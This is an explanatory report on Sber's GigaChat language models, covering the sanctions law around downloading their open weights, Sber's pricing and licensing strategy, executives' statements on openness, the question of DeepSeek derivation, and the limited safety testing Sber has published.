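A licence gives the copyright owner's permission, but it can't override a government's ban. The US blocking sanctions on Sberbank rest on Executive Order 14024, which forbids Americans to provide funds, goods or services to a blocked company or to receive them from it. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, applies the same rules to any company that is at least half owned by blocked ones. The rules therefore apply to SaluteDevices, despite its new name, if Sber still owns at least half of it.

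An American company clearly can't pay for the GigaChat API or buy technical support from Sber without authorisation from OFAC. A free download of the weights is harder to judge because it involves no payment.

The argument that Americans are forbidden to use the weights starts from the wording of the order, which has no exception for free goods and services. The Treasury's regulations also count copyrights as property. If copyright protects the weights, Sber still owns that copyright after releasing them under the MIT licence, and an American who uses them may be dealing in a blocked company's property.

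The opposing argument rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind the order. It doesn't let the president restrict trade in "information or informational materials", such as publications and films. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on this exemption when they halted US restrictions on TikTok. OFAC accepts the exemption only for works that already exist, which helps the case for GigaChat 4's weights because they are finished and public.

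No OFAC guidance appears to deal directly with free model weights. The closest is its September 2022 guidance on Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service then under sanctions. OFAC stated that Americans could copy the service's open-source code, put it online, teach it and print it in textbooks. That is encouraging for a researcher who wants to study GigaChat, but much less help to a company that wants to run its customer service on the model, because OFAC was writing about code as something to read and discuss.

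Working with Sber is legally riskier than downloading its models. An American who sends Sber's developers a correction to their code is arguably providing a service to a blocked company, even if the work is unpaid. Faisal advises anyone in the United States to check the rules before downloading or using the weights.

Faisal also suggests that labs outside the reach of US sanctions can use GigaChat 4 commercially without a custom licence. The licence does allow this, but other governments have sanctions too. Britain froze Sberbank's assets in April 2022, and the EU did the same that July. Both freezes mainly forbid making money or other resources available to the bank, so a free download is less obviously a problem there than in the United States. Payments are a problem in more places, because in June 2024 the US Treasury widened its threat of sanctions against foreign banks to cover significant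 transactions with companies blocked under the order, including Sberbank.

Websites that host the models may be more directly exposed to sanctions than their users, because hosting is itself a service to Sber. OFAC has a general licence for some internet services to Russia, including web hosting, but it may not cover a model library run by a blocked bank. GitHub removed two Sber accounts in 2022, but it now hosts the technical report for GigaChat 4, and Hugging Face hosts the weights. There appear to be no reports of either site removing ai-forever or ai-sage since then.

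If Hugging Face did remove ai-sage, the MIT licence would still let anyone with a copy of the models it covers publish them elsewhere. But the sites' willingness to host the models doesn't protect American users, because OFAC can still bring a case years later. In 2024 Congress extended the time limit for doing so from five years to ten.

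## How Sber gives GigaChat away and sells it

Sber publishes the weights of its best GigaChat models and also earns money from them. Companies pay for a model they could download because running it takes expensive hardware and staff who can maintain it.

### What Sber sells

The main paid service is API access, where a customer's program sends text to a model on the provider's computers and the customer pays for each token. Cloud.ru, a cloud provider formerly called SberCloud, offers GigaChat this way in its Evolution Foundation Models catalogue. In July 2026 it charged 96 roubles per million input tokens and 289 per million output tokens, according to CNews' report on GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. Cloud.ru also advertises that its infrastructure meets the requirements for Russian state information systems, which should help it win government customers.

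At those prices, a company that sends a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back pays 153,800 roubles a month, or roughly $2,000. The weights are free, but the launch instructions for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* split the model across eight graphics processors. At about $30,000 each, a typical price for Nvidia's H100, the processors alone would cost the same as about ten years of API access at that volume. Downloading makes financial sense only for a company that has far more traffic or already owns the hardware. Others may download the model to keep their data in-house.

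API prices are falling. Миронов (2026), in *"Сбер" и "Яндекс" резко понизили стоимость ИИ-генерации*, reports an analysis by the software platform Nodul, which found that the price of GigaChat Lite, a cheaper model, fell from 0.20 to 0.065 roubles per thousand tokens between October 2025 and August 2026. According to the same report, foreign models were up to ten times cheaper, but its only example, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 0.0375 roubles per thousand input tokens, a little over half the price of GigaChat Lite.

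Sber also sells GigaChat for installation on customers' own computers. When it published Ultra Preview in November 2025, it promised corporate clients a version of Ultra that would cost less to run on their own servers, but gave no price. The MIT licence doesn't entitle anyone to installation, tuning or support, so Sber can charge for these even when the model is free.

Some of the free software leads customers to the paid service. For example, GigaChain's *GigaChat Python SDK* is a library that lets programmers add GigaChat to their applications, but it contains no model and connects to the API instead.

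### How the line between free and paid moved

In 2023 Sber gave away ruGPT-3.5, the model it had based GigaChat on, but kept the chat product closed. Developers had to train the model for conversation themselves.

By 2025 Sber was giving away chat models too, but not its best ones. *GigaChat Family* describes three open models with 20 billion parameters each, including two chat models, and three stronger ones (Lite, Pro and MAX) that Sber offered only as a service. On HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, the better open chat model solved 38% and GigaChat 2 MAX solved 87%. On a Russian version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 60% and 81%. Sber had offered the three open models through its API before releasing them.

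The release of Ultra Preview in November 2025 was only a partial break with this policy, because Sber was still training the model. The preview averaged 43.6 on four tests of conversation, well below the 59.1 of GigaChat 2 Max, the older paid model, according to results Sber later published on the *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* page. It had not been through the full final stage of training on better and worse answers. A company that wanted the best Russian chatbot therefore still had a reason to pay. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, which did go through that stage, averaged 81.6. With its release in 2026, a free GigaChat clearly overtook the old paid flagship.

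Sber published the weights of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in the same month that Cloud.ru began selling access to it, so customers were paying mainly for hosting. The reasoning version was a separate model, which Cloud.ru added in September (CNews, *Cloud.ru открыл бизнесу доступ к новой модели GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning*, 2026). GigaChat 4 combines quick answers and longer reasoning in one set of weights, so anyone who downloads it gets both.

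| Date | Free to download | Available to businesses only as a service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | ruGPT-3.5 | GigaChat |
| Early 2025 | Three 20-billion-parameter GigaChat models | Lite, Pro and MAX |
| November 2025 | GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview and Lightning | GigaChat 2 Max |
| July 2026 | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | – |
| November 2026 | GigaChat 4, and GigaChat 4 37B for individuals | GigaChat 4 37B |

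As the last row shows, businesses can have the large GigaChat 4 model for free but have to pay for the small one, the reverse of how Sber offered its models in 2025.

### Why is the large model free and the small one restricted?

In 8-bit form, each of GigaChat 4's 708 billion parameters takes one byte, so the weights alone need about 708 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s has only 640 gigabytes. Sber recommends two such servers, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. That leaves about 572 gigabytes for the text the model is working on, which can be up to a million tokens per request. The more precise 16-bit version takes twice as much memory, and Faisal reports that it needs four servers.

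Antipov explains that each specialised layer of GigaChat 4 uses eight of 256 experts for a token, plus one that it always uses. The next token may need a different eight, so the whole model has to be in memory, as with any mixture of experts.

| | GigaChat 4 | GigaChat 4 37B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 708 billion | 37 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 41 billion | About 4 billion |
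| Memory for 8-bit weights | About 708 GB | About 40 GB |
| Setup demonstrated by Sber | 16 H100s | 1 H100 |
| Free for companies to run | Yes | No |

Sber probably gave the 37B model a non-commercial licence to protect its sales. A company that can run the model on one processor has much less need for an API. Sber advertises the model in В городе N for tasks such as customer support, which are high-volume and so bring in a lot of revenue when a provider charges per token. Businesses will have to get the model from Evolution Foundation Models.

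The model is also good enough for customers to choose it over larger ones. Sber reports that in reasoning mode it averaged 81.1 on 14 tests, compared with 77.2 for GigaChat 3.5, which is more than 11 times its size. Sber also plans to use the smaller model for simple requests in the GigaChat assistant and keep the flagship for harder ones.

A permissive licence would also let other cloud companies sell GigaChat 4 37B. immers.cloud already offers free test access to an earlier model, GigaChat 3 Lightning, through its own API, as the MIT licence allows. According to the company's *GigaChat3-10B-A1.8B* page, the model runs on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. If GigaChat 4 37B had the same licence, a rival could rent one H100 and try to undercut Cloud.ru.

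But protecting sales is probably not Sber's only aim, because it restricted the small model and not the flagship. Large banks and state companies, likely among the biggest customers for AI, can afford the sixteen processors the flagship needs, and rival cloud providers can host it too. A business can also easily avoid the small model's restriction by using Qwen 3.6 35B, an open Chinese model of similar size. Sber reports that Qwen averaged 59.1 on 31 tests, compared with 62.8 for GigaChat 4 37B. The licence protects sales mainly to customers who need that small advantage or insist on a Russian model.

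Protecting sales is the most likely reason for the non-commercial licence, though the evidence is circumstantial. Sber doesn't appear to have given another reason, and the advertisement mentions the licence without explaining it. Safety would be a poor explanation, since anyone can download the weights and a non-commercial clause is unlikely to deter a criminal. Sber may also want to sell the model for a few months and relax the licence later, but that would still be a commercial reason.

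### What Sber's executives say about openness

Three Sber executives have given reasons for publishing the models. Andrey Belevtsev, then head of technology and AI, said in the November 2025 announcement carried by Mid-East.Info that sharing technology mattered more than locking it down. He said any Russian company, "whether a bank or startup", could install the models on its own closed systems and train them on confidential data without losing control of it.

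This was a fair description of that day's release, since a bank could install Ultra Preview and a startup could at least install Lightning. It fits GigaChat 4 less well, because few startups have the two servers of H100s that a bank could use to run the flagship, and the licence keeps them from using the model they could afford to run. Sber never presented its open releases as a replacement for selling models, and Belevtsev announced the paid corporate version of Ultra in the same statement.

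Alexander Vedyakhin, the first deputy chairman of Sber's executive board, described a mixed approach in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Независимая газета's *Сбер* (2026) summarises his argument that Russia doesn't choose between open source and corporate products but builds on a balance of the two. This is the most accurate of the three accounts, since Sber does both, but it is also the least informative, because almost any mix of free and paid models would count as a balance.

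Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI development at Sber, gave two reasons in October 2026. The first was transparency. *В Сбербанке оценили влияние политики открытости при создании ИИ-моделей* (Фещук, 2026) quotes him as saying that all of Sber's flagship models are public and that any engineer can study their design and confirm that they are fully Russian. Engineers can study the design, but Sber has not published the training data.

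Frolov's second reason was influence on the foundations of AI around the world. Ведомости put this in the headline of its 2026 article, *Сбербанк назвал открытые ИИ-модели инструментом влияния на мировой рынок*. Sber promotes the models abroad, with English-language announcements in the Middle East and South Africa. A permissive licence makes them easier to adopt, though sanctions make adoption harder.

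A bigger obstacle is that foreign developers have other free models to choose from. In the same interview, Frolov estimated that Sber was about six months behind Chinese models and twelve months behind the best American ones, mainly because of limited access to advanced chips (Фещук, 2026, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*). GigaChat 4 scored 71% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 62% for DeepSeek 4.1. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, it scored 24% and DeepSeek 4.1 scored 43%. Its clearest advantage is in Russian conversation, where it scored 86 points and Qwen 3.5, the closest competitor, scored 82, according to Sber's figures in ITWeb.

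GigaChat will therefore probably have the most influence where people use Russian. Frolov seemed to accept this when he told the interviewer that Sber's job was to solve Russia's problems, not to beat anyone. If Sber wanted as much influence abroad as possible, it would also have good reason to put GigaChat 4 37B under the MIT licence, because many more developers could run it.

### Is GigaChat based on DeepSeek?

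Frolov's remark about fully Russian models touches on a dispute over whether Sber took weights from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and trained them further. Sber's developers had already described GigaChat 3 as trained from scratch. AI-Radar reported that they explicitly denied using DeepSeek's weights when they released GigaChat 3.1.

GigaChat resembles DeepSeek's models in more than the file names in its first open version, and Sber acknowledges this. In its description of GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, ai-sage calls the model "inspired by DeepSeek V3" and names three shared features: a mixture of experts; multi-head latent attention, which compresses the model's record of earlier text to save memory; and multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict several tokens at a time. Sber refers users who want to run GigaChat 3.1 Ultra to DeepSeek's instructions. In GigaChat 4, 16 layers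 use DeepSeek's method for picking out the relevant parts of a long text, and another 48 use linear attention.

None of this shows that Sber copied weights. DeepSeek has published its designs, so any developer can build a model with the same design and train it from scratch. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and GigaChat 3 Ultra has 702 billion. Simple fine-tuning doesn't change a model's size, so GigaChat can't be just a fine-tune of V3, though Sber could in theory have enlarged DeepSeek's model first.

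Because the weights are published, an engineer can check whether one model was fine-tuned from the other by comparing their weights layer by layer. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so copied weights would still closely match the original. Two models trained separately would show almost no match, even with the same design, because they start from different random numbers. The intermediate checkpoints of GigaChat 3.5 and GigaChat 4 could also help, since a model trained from scratch should perform badly at an early checkpoint and improve steadily at later ones.

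It is much harder to tell whether GigaChat learned from another model's answers. Sber included about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text (text written by AI models) in the wider training data for GigaChat 3.1. The model page lists the kinds of text but doesn't name the models that wrote it. If DeepSeek wrote some of it, GigaChat could have picked up some of DeepSeek's knowledge and habits, and comparing the two models' weights wouldn't reveal this.

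So an engineer could confirm that Sber trained the weights itself, but not that GigaChat is "fully Russian" in any broader sense, because parts of the design are Chinese and the processors Sber recommends are American.

### Safety tests and filters

Sber publishes little about the safety of its open models. The 2025 paper has the most detail. Human trainers considered safety when they judged answers, and Sber tested the models on ruHHH, a Russian test of whether a model can recognise honest, helpful and harmless behaviour. The model chooses the better of two answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

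| Model | Weights public? | Score on harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GigaChat-A3B-base | Yes | 55% |
| GigaChat-A3B-instruct | Yes | 76% |
| GigaChat-A3B-instruct 1.5 | Yes | 79% |
| GigaChat 2 MAX | No | 95% |
| Humans | – | 95% |

The open models did worse than the paid one, but the harmlessness part has only 58 questions, so the difference between MAX and the better open chat model is only nine answers. The test is also limited because a model may recognise that one answer is less harmful and still write dangerous instructions when a user asks for them.

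Later documents add little about safety. The GigaChat 3.1 Ultra page gives scores for knowledge, mathematics, code and conversation, but none for safety. A more recent entry by the GigaChat team on the leaderboard of MERA, a set of tests for Russian-language models, shows 87% on ruHHH overall and 88% on a test of recognising hate speech. Antipov and Faisal both describe the GigaChat 4 technical report, but neither mentions a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Such a test would matter more for GigaChat 4 than for earlier models, because GigaChat 4 can run code and use outside services for hours without supervision.

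In July 2026 Sber published a list of 37 threats to AI systems and 51 ways they could arise (CNews, *Сбербанк открыл доступ к собственной обновленной модели угроз для систем искусственного интеллекта*, 2026). The threats include data leaks and unauthorised actions by AI agents. A company that installs GigaChat could use the list to plan its defences, but the list is general guidance and doesn't show how GigaChat behaves.

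The 2025 paper also describes a "censorship filter" in Sber's hosted API that is meant to reduce inappropriate content, though it doesn't list the subjects the filter blocks. The filter is separate from the weights, so people who download a model don't get it. They get only the caution that Sber trained into the model, which is hardly any in a base model, and they can weaken it with further training.

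The paper also asks people not to use the models for disinformation, discrimination or censorship. These requests have no legal force, because the MIT licence contains no such conditions.

If someone finds a dangerous flaw in the hosted GigaChat, Sber can change the filter, replace the model or block the customer. With the open models, it can publish a corrected version and delete the old one from Hugging Face, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.
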